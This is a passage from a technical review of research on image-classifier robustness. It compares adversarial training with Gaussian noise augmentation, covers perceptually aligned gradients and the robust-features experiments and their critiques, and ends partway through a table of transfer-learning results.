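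The way the noise is added can also change which method does better. With noise on only half the images, which reduces overfitting to a single noise level, Gaussian augmentation beat L2 training by 1.6 points across all corruptions, but the two methods tied when the noise corruptions were excluded. Ford and colleagues' random σ is a compromise, since some images get almost no noise. When they raised the upper limit of σ from 0.1 to 0.4, average accuracy fell to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

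It is unclear why the network that Ford and colleagues tested reached 80.9% with an L∞ budget of 8/255, about seven points more than Kireev and colleagues' network with the same budget. Kireev and colleagues point to the larger architecture and different training settings. But Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet of the same size at 8/255 and got only 76.7%, so size alone is probably not the reason. Their ordinary Wide ResNet scored 58.5%, compared with 75.6% for Kireev and colleagues' version, so gaps of a few points between networks from different papers mean little.

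The ranking can also depend on how the same results are summarised. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error and averages the ratios as a percentage, so lower is better. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) used an ordinary network as the baseline, which gives that network an mCE of 100. The adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 81% compared with 77%, but its mCE was 108, worse than the baseline. The ordinary network makes few errors on brightness changes and fog, so extra errors there produce large ratios. On brightness changes, adversarial training raised the error from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6. On glass blur, it cut the error from 43% to 20%, but this lowers the ratio only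 from 1 to 0.46.

### Why small budgets work best

Sridhar and colleagues also found that small budgets worked best for corruptions when training with L∞ attacks. Among the budgets they tried, 2/255 gave the best corruption accuracy for both architectures, 82.0% for ResNet-18 and 84.0% for the Wide ResNet. For resisting attacks, however, the best training budget was larger than the attack's. For example, the ResNet-18 that best withstood an attack of 4/255 had trained at 8/255.

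Kireev and colleagues attribute the preference to the loss of clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies more clean images also starts from a lower accuracy on corrupted ones, and beyond a certain budget this loss outweighs the added robustness. The best budget was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while accuracy on fog and contrast was highest without adversarial training.

Training on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.1 also helps against corruptions dozens of times larger. For noise, this is because very little of its length lies along any one direction. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a norm of about 5.3, but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 in the most damaging direction, roughly as far as the attack does. This explanation doesn't apply to blur or compression, which change pixels in a structured way, so the gains there need another one.

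Kireev and colleagues chose the budget using the test corruptions themselves, which could have inflated their results. They got the same L2 budget when they chose it using four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning.

### Larger images and other changes

Adversarial training helped much less on larger images. Kireev and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where L2 training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Training with noise on half the images raised it to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Training with noise on all images lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%. These averages include the noise corruptions, so they probably overstate how much noise training helps with other corruptions.

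File compression complicates results on ImageNet-C, because Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute it as JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the distributed files, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. A network can apparently handle Gaussian noise and still fail when mild compression changes the noise's fine structure.

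The gains on corruptions didn't carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar image. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, L2 training and ordinary training both scored 33.2%, and training with noise on half the images scored 32.6%. On ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs, all three scored between 5% and 6%.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain the gains on noise and blur and the losses on fog and contrast. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across large areas and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Many kinds of blur mainly remove high frequencies, while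 fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones.

They hypothesized that both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. To test this, they added wave patterns of L2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and measured the error rate for each. The ordinary network was sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies. Both training methods made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. In a second test, they added random noise of length 8 restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

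They also trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies, with no noise and no attacker. Accuracy is in percent.

| | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
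| Filter only | 92.4 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 83.0 |

The filter reproduced the general pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that frequency matters. It helped more than either training method on Gaussian blur but much less on shot noise, so networks trained on noise or attacks must learn something about handling noise besides ignoring fine detail. Frequency also doesn't explain why Gaussian augmentation was so much more harmful on contrast changes than adversarial training was, when the two were almost equal on fog.

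A network that ignores high frequencies loses real information about the classes. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with only the high frequencies left, and the networks reached about 50% accuracy even though people could barely see the remaining patterns. Losing this information could explain part of the drop in clean accuracy that both training methods cause.

PGD perturbations against the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like natural images. The ordinary network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so removing high frequencies from its inputs would not stop an attacker.

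Training based on this account did not make a network robust to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but can't ignore low ones, because low frequencies make up most of the image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as harder to achieve.

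The losses on fog and contrast are avoidable, though. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains on a mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Accuracy was 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast changes. The average over all corruptions was 86.1%, higher than with noise or adversarial training.

### Combining attacks with noise or other augmentation

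Ford et al., Yin et al. and Kireev et al. all compared plain Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training as separate methods. Kireev et al. came closest to combining the two in an experiment on ImageNet-100. They started from adversarial noise training, an existing method that uses a learned noise generator and includes some Gaussian noise. They then added RLAT, their own variant of adversarial training, which attacks the image and several of the network's internal layers, each within an L2 ball. Adding RLAT raised corruption accuracy from 57.7% to 58.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 85.3%.

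Ordinary L2 adversarial training did combine well with AugMix, another mixture of image transformations. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix alone reached about 87% accuracy, and adding L2 attacks raised this to 88.3%. Attacks can therefore add robustness that varied augmentation doesn't provide. They may not do the same for Gaussian noise, because its strengths and weaknesses overlap more with those of adversarial training. A direct test would train the same network with noise, with L2 attacks and with both, tune each version individually, and report results for fog, contrast and the noise corruptions separately.

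## What inspection of trained image networks shows about their features

Researchers examine a network's features by optimising an image until it produces a chosen activation or output, then looking at the result. This is more direct than measuring accuracy on corrupted images, which reveals little about which features the network uses. The optimised images contain recognisable objects if the network was adversarially trained, but mostly look like noise or the starting image if it was trained ordinarily. Networks trained with Gaussian noise and no adversarial attack can also give recognisable images, so the attack may not be essential.

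### Finding an image that matches a representation

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with L2 PGD and no Gaussian noise, using a budget of 3.0, a random start and seven steps of length 0.5. Most of their experiments were on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. On this easier dataset the robust network reached 92.4% clean accuracy and 81.9% robust accuracy, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for an ordinary network. They repeated the main experiments on the full ImageNet and got nearly identical results.

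Their main test is called inversion. It takes a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and changes the source until its representation R matches the target's:

$$\min_\delta\; \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

The optimisation ran for 10,000 gradient steps with no effective limit on δ. (The nominal limit was a length of 1,000, but no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart.) With the ordinary network, the optimised image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. Two images with nothing visible in common can therefore give the output layer almost identical inputs. With the robust network, the optimised image resembled the target in its main features, whether the source was another photograph or pure noise.

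Inverting the robust network's representation also worked for targets from ImageNet classes missing from the training set, and for structured random patterns. The representation must therefore contain more about an image than the network needs to tell nine classes apart.

Adversarial training makes the representation change slowly with the image, and this effect extends well beyond the region that training covered. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it occurs only close to each image, since even that would force the optimiser to make large changes of some kind. They repeated the inversion with a limit on the L2 distance from the source. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's with only a small change to the image, while the robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than the training budget of 3.0.

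A slowly changing representation explains only part of this result. If a perturbation of length 1 can move the representation by at most s, then moving it by 30 takes a perturbation of length at least 30/s, which is 3 for s = 10 and 60 for s = 0.5. The image has to change a lot in the second case, but a meaningless pattern of length 60 would also satisfy the bound. The runs with a tight limit are better evidence of meaningful features. The match was poor, but the small changes to the source already contained visible features of the target.

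Inversion can also blend two images. Engstrom and colleagues took a weighted average of two images' representations and searched for an image that matched it. The robust network produced plausible intermediate images, whereas averaging the pixels overlays two transparent pictures. The ordinary network's results looked much like the pixel average, where the search started.

### Visualising single units

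In feature visualisation, researchers search for an image that strongly activates one unit of the representation. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 gradient steps of length 1, starting from random photographs or noise. For the ordinary network, this produced abstract patterns or images close to the starting image. For the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images.

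They also looked up which test images activated each unit most, and found the same patterns there as in the artificial images. This check matters because the optimiser could have found a pattern that activates the unit but never occurs in photographs.

Earlier visualisation methods used smoothness penalties, random shifts or image generators to make the results look natural, which makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from these constraints. Engstrom and colleagues used none of them. When they stopped the optimisation as soon as the chosen unit's activation exceeded all the others, the optimisation had added stripes or red limbs to a photograph and left the rest intact.

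Engstrom and colleagues explain these results by arguing that small L2 perturbations don't affect people's judgements, so a network trained to be unaffected by them has to give up features that people don't use. The evidence for this is visual, and most of the published examples were chosen at random, which limits cherry-picking. However, they judged the resemblance themselves and didn't report what share of units gave a recognisable pattern.

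Spatial frequency could also explain some of the contrast, since Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Smooth changes look more natural than fine grain even when they depict nothing, but smoothness alone wouldn't make a picture resemble a particular target.

### Gaussian noise without an attacker

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following the gradient of a class's score makes an image look more like that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether this requires adversarial training. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 and turned it into a smoothed classifier. Starting from an image x₀, they maximised the target class's average score over noisy copies:

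$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_2\le 40}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[s_t(x+\sigma z)\big]$$

Here s_t is the score for class t before the softmax. They took 300 steps of length 0.7 and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. The limit of 40 is more than 13 times the budget of 3.0 that Engstrom and colleagues used for training, which allows changes large enough to draw a new object.

The images for the smoothed classifier and for an adversarially trained network resembled the target class, while those for an ordinary network did not. Kaur and colleagues also generated images starting from random seeds whose colours roughly matched a class. These looked like the class too, but often lacked overall coherence. An image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 1.0, the optimiser tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts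 of the object over the image.

Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye, with no outside raters or numerical measure. They also chose what to optimise partly by appearance, because maximising the average score gave more convincing images than minimising the cross-entropy loss. Their images show that the effect occurs without adversarial training, but not how its strength compares with the effect adversarial training produces.

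The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of noise during training from those of noise at test time either. The smoothed classifier was trained on noisy images, and its gradients are averaged over noisy copies of the input. Such averaging can sharpen gradient pictures even for ordinary networks (SmoothGrad). Kaur and colleagues found that images made with one noise draw per step were only slightly less developed than those made with 20; for example, a terrier had fewer ears. This suggests that heavy averaging at each step isn't necessary, but 300 steps with fresh noise still average over 300 draws. Applying the same procedure to a network trained without noise would separate the two effects.

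Kaur and colleagues also ran the procedure on networks trained with SmoothAdv. These networks have much higher certified accuracy than networks trained on noise alone, but the researchers saw no large difference in image quality. Either noise alone produces most of the visible effect, or the eye can't detect what adversarial training adds.

### A gradient-matching term in the training loss

Pang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the loss function. Let p(x|y) be the probability density of images in class y. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score of the density, points towards more typical images of the class. Image generators known as diffusion models work by estimating this quantity. For small σ, Pang and colleagues prove that the average loss under Gaussian augmentation is approximately

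$$\text{clean loss}\;+\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x\log q(y|x)\cdot\nabla_x\log p(x|y)\big]$$

where q(y|x) is the network's probability for the correct label. The proof treats the noise as blurring the data density, in the same way that heat spreads through a material. The density then changes at a rate given by its second derivatives. Integration by parts moves one of these derivatives onto the network's log-probability, which leaves a product of two gradients.

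Gaussian augmentation links the network's gradient to the distribution of the data, even though training never estimates that distribution. Pang and colleagues take this link as evidence that robust training has something in common with training an image generator.

The sign of the term is a problem for this explanation, however. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a negative product, which should make the network's gradient point away from typical images. Suppose a class has one-dimensional inputs, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network's log-probability near the centre is −x²/2. Its gradient is −x, which points towards the centre of the class, as a perceptually aligned gradient should. The density's score is also −x, so the average product is 1, and with σ = 0.5 the extra term adds 0.125 to the loss. Flattening the network's probability would remove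 this penalty. The formula connects the gradient to the data but doesn't explain why following the gradient produces a recognisable object.

For an L2 attack, Pang and colleagues' alternative measure, SCORE, equals the clean error plus 2ε times the average distance between the gradients of the true and predicted probabilities for the most likely label, to first order in ε. Lowering SCORE would therefore make the network's gradients more like the true ones, but ordinary adversarial training lowers it only indirectly and up to a point. Also, if the true label never changes within the attack budget, the true gradient there is zero, and matching it only makes the network flat there. Pang and colleagues say they don't regard their explanations as conclusive.

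### Robustness in directions away from the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, and researchers often model them as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Small movements along the surface turn one plausible image into another, while movements perpendicular to it add patterns that don't occur in real images.

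Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network's gradient lies along the surface exactly to the extent that the network is insensitive to noise perpendicular to the surface. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 1 perpendicular to it, the perpendicular component makes up 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the gradient's squared length, and perpendicular noise causes 10% of the mean squared change in the output. This holds for very small noise, where the network is effectively linear. The two properties are nearly the same, so the main question is why training should remove perpendicular sensitivity in particular.

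L2 attacks and Gaussian noise treat all directions equally, so the asymmetry comes from the rest of the training loss. If a network becomes less sensitive to changes along the surface where real images lie, it has more trouble telling those images apart, which raises the loss. It can become less sensitive to changes perpendicular to the surface without raising the loss, because no training images differ in those directions. In ridge regression, for example, the weights are always a combination of the training inputs, so the model doesn't respond to changes perpendicular to them.

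If this explanation is right, strengthening robust training should first reduce the network's sensitivity perpendicular to the surface, with little effect on accuracy. Strengthening it further should also reduce sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy should fall too.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained with L2 PGD, with Gaussian noise for smoothing, or with a penalty on the gradient's length, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface's directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As predicted, with all three methods, networks trained at low strengths were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the surface than to noise along it. Stronger training reduced the perpendicular sensitivity and left sensitivity along the surface roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength,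 sensitivity along the surface and accuracy both dropped steeply.

They also measured gradient alignment instead of judging it by eye. They used a diffusion model to estimate the score of the class density at each image, then compared this estimate with the classifier's gradient using a standard measure of visual similarity. For all three training methods, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. A large enough budget or σ therefore reduces alignment as well as accuracy. PGD training on ImageNet downsampled to 64×64 showed the same rise and fall.

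A second part of the theory explains why gradients highlight the object rather than the whole picture. If the background has nothing to do with the label, an ideal classifier's gradients are zero there. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network.

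This explanation covers both adversarial training and noise training, so it fits the finding of Kaur and colleagues better than any explanation that depends on an attacker. Its main gap is the step from training to perpendicular robustness, which Srinivas and colleagues support with experiments and a plausible argument but do not prove. Their alignment score also depends on two other networks, a diffusion model and the one inside the similarity measure, rather than on human judgments. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) presents a method for finding small, realistic changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer. The method uses adversarially trained networks because their gradients are aligned, which the paper explains by the same geometry.

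### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the reverse might also be true. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks only on clean images and adding a second term to the loss. For every class, this term rewards a small angle between the gradient of the class's score and a target direction chosen in advance. It ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't directly reward flatness.

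The experiments used several target directions. The simplest pointed from the training image towards one arbitrary image of the class. Others pointed towards the class's average image or the nearest of a limited set of examples. The most elaborate was the difference between a diffusion model's score estimates with and without the class label. The table gives a ResNet-18's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks.

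| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (L2, ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 |
| Target: class average | 81.4 | 47.3 |
| Target: nearest example | 80.7 | 42.1 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 |
| L2 adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 |

All four targets made the network much more robust, although L2 adversarial training did better on both measures. But against a larger attack with ε = 1.0, the diffusion targets gave 30.4% accuracy and adversarial training 18.8%. The diffusion targets also did better on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, with 66.0% robust accuracy compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3.

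It is less clear that the perceptual quality of the gradients caused the robustness. Directions towards one arbitrary photograph gave 46.6%, although a person asked to turn a cat into a truck would be unlikely to draw such a change. These directions vary smoothly from image to image, and a network whose gradients vary smoothly may be harder to attack whatever the gradients depict. Ganz and colleagues found that a heavier weight on the alignment term gave better-looking images and more robustness, but the weight also controls how strictly the network has to follow smooth directions. Training with smooth but meaningless targets would show how much the content matters.

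The best results also involve Gaussian noise indirectly, because diffusion models learn their score estimates by removing it from images, though the classifier itself was not trained on noisy or attacked images.

### What an optimised image can establish

A recognisable image shows that a pattern is enough to activate a unit or raise a class's score, but not that the network relies on that pattern in photographs or has no fragile features left. In the ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues inspected, perturbations within the training budget still caused errors on about 39% of the images it had classified correctly.

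Gradients can also contain patterns that have no effect on the classification. Adding the same function h(x) to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores, but it adds the gradient of h to the gradient of every score. With a suitable h, those gradients can look like almost anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of ordinary classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. It argues that robust classifiers are less prone to this because the attack used in training depends on the gradients.

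That argument works for the gradient of the loss but not for the gradient of a single class score, because h, the component that all the class scores share, cancels out of the attacked loss too. Kaur and colleagues followed the gradients of single scores and found the resulting images more convincing than those from the cross-entropy loss. Some of that visual quality could therefore come from h, which plays no part in choosing between classes.

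Each optimised image is also one of a vast number of images that would give the same output. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and compares it with the set that people would confidently assign to that class. Gradient ascent from a photograph reaches only a few images in the network's set, and these may be unusually easy to recognise.

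### Tests with human raters

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks with ε = 3. They started from an image that strongly activated the output unit for one class. An evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't use gradients, then searched for images that differed as much as possible from it at a chosen layer while still activating the unit. Instead of relying on their own judgement, the researchers asked 25 people to identify the class of the resulting images from 12 options.

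When the search maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the robust network's images more easily than the ordinary network's. This agrees with a 2023 study by Feather and co-workers, which Tausani and colleagues summarise. In that study, images matched to a photograph's late-layer activations were unintelligible when made with ordinary networks and much easier to recognise when made with adversarially trained ones.

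The advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference in deeper layers, as the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that L2 adversarial training doesn't make a network's high-level invariances more interpretable. The search used a generator trained on natural pictures, which affects how the images look, but both networks had the same generator. The result limits what inversion can show, because even if images with matching representations look alike, a network can give the same answer to images with very different deep activations for reasons that people don't share.

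In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took each pair of robust classifiers and searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two confidently placed in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 such images.

The four classifiers predicted people's choices with between 48.6% and 51.3% accuracy, while the majority view of other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8%. The two classifiers in a pair always disagree on these images, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four has to be about 50%. The important finding is that people mostly agreed with one another about images that at least one robust classifier got wrong.

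Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some, but not all, of people's judgements on these images.

Reznik and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Golan and co-workers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified an artificial image differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But images that two robust networks classified differently were often unrecognisable. Adversarial training can thus bring a network closer to human judgement than ordinary training does and still leave a wide gap. The 2026 study does not measure this gap for networks trained with L2 attacks or Gaussian noise, because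 its four main classifiers were all trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 and the 17 others came from an L∞ leaderboard.

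## Tests of what the features are good for

Researchers have also studied networks' features by training second networks on them, applying them to new datasets and comparing them with human and animal vision.

### A training set built from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether training data alone can make a network robust, without adversarial training. They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with L2 PGD, using ε = 0.5 and seven steps. Then they replaced every training image x with a new image that had nearly the same representation in this robust network. They made each new image by inversion, starting from another training image chosen at random and taking 1,000 gradient steps toward the representation of x. The new image kept the label of x.

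The random starting image makes the features that the robust network ignores useless for predicting the new label. Matching representations should leave those features as they were in the starting image, whose class is unrelated to the new label. This assumes that the gradient steps don't alter them.

They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they built a second dataset by the same procedure from an ordinary network's representation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

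| Training | Clean | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 PGD, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The control rules out the procedure itself as the source of the robustness. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, since attacks with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the new images don't simply encode the first network's weights.

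However, ordinary training on "robust" images still leaves a network far more fragile than adversarial training does. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise instead of photographs, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.3% on the new training images, 62.5% on test images converted in the same way and 48.3% on the original test images. About half the drop came from poor generalisation and half from the difference between converted and real images.

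### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment, the relabelling test, isolates the fragile features by labelling each training image as the class that an attack pushed it towards. Ilyas and colleagues made these images with L2 PGD against an ordinary network, using a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. The table gives the percent accuracy of a new network, trained on these images, on clean, correctly labelled test images.

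| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked images, always the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row reports the harder test. Every dog in that CIFAR-10 training set is labeled "frog", so a network could fit the labels by learning that anything shaped like a dog is a frog, but it would then misclassify almost every clean test image. The trained network instead gave the correct class for 43.7% of the clean test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. It had relied more on the fragile patterns that the attack added than on the visible content.

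When an adversarially trained network generated the perturbations, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted class for 65.5%. Attacks with ε = 0.5 rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these perturbations contained few useful patterns from the target class.

Fragile features also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class data, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those data were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead.

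### The objections in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies. None of the attempts at replication failed. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the mislabelled-data results with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

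Goh's objection was that robust features could leak into the training set with random labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature averages 0 for that label. The attack raises the average to 0.1, and lowers it to −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network can learn this slight difference, and it will then classify clean cats and dogs correctly because the feature is at full strength in clean images. With next-class labels this can't happen, because every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the attack only raises the feature from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

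To measure the leak, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. The total accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The leak therefore accounts for a larger share of the result than he suggests, and nonlinear features might reveal more leakage. With next-class labels, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no leak in that data and considered it plausible that fragile features explain most of the next-class result.

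Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that teach a network nothing useful. His attack raises the target class's probability in one network while keeping ten separately trained networks on the correct answer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the target class and y the correct one. The attack succeeded against f 99.3% of the time, but the same images fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Images from ordinary PGD fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. Training on his examples gave 2.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 33.2% for ordinary PGD examples. His budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the experiment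 doesn't show how easy it is to find such examples at 0.5.

He also constructed a task with no fragile features. Each image is solid black or white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L∞ attacks up to 0.9 on this task. But after a ResNet-18 was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, an L∞ perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

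Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both of Nakkiran's results. They claim only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, so fixing the other causes would not eliminate them all, and they don't hold the dataset alone responsible. They also see Nakkiran's attack as support for the link between useful features and transfer between networks, since a new network learned nothing from examples that fooled no other network.

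In a third comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the attack mattered. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. The wrong labels came from another network's errors, which depend on the features that network uses. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. They argue that adversarial examples pass on features in the same way, which could work only if the features were useful. I think this answers the objection, though it means that learning from wrong labels isn't special to adversarial examples.

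*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* proposes judging a feature by how useful it is across several training paradigms, to find out whether fragile features are useful outside classification.

### Would Gaussian noise remove the same features?

Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to affect non-robust features more than robust ones, but they didn't build a dataset from a noise-trained network. Their mathematical model gives some support for this. In the model, inputs from two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

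They prove that training against a weak L2 attacker still finds the correct means but overestimates the variances. (The proof slightly relaxes the limit on the attacker.) A coordinate with true variance v gets the value

$$v_{\text{attack}}=\frac{v}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda}+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ increases with ε. Gaussian augmentation has a simpler effect, because independent noise just adds its own variance and gives v + σ².

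Consider two coordinates that are equally informative, each with a mean one standard deviation from zero. With 1/λ and σ² both set to 0.1, the classifier's weights are:

| Training | Mean 1, variance 1 | Mean 0.1, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| L2 attack | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Ordinary training gives the small, fragile coordinate ten times the weight of the large one. Training with either kind of perturbation brings the two weights close together, so in this model noise has nearly the same effect as adversarial perturbations. A deep network has more ways to respond to noise than a model with one weight per coordinate, so this calculation is only a reason to run the experiment.

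### Transfer to new image datasets

In transfer learning, a network trained on a large dataset is the starting point for a smaller task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested how well ImageNet networks trained with L2 attacks transfer in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so the robust networks' lower clean accuracy should have put them at a disadvantage.

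The tests covered 12 datasets and used two methods. The first froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its representation. The second fine-tuned all the weights. The results for each dataset use the best architecture, training settings and, for robust networks, ε. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
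|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
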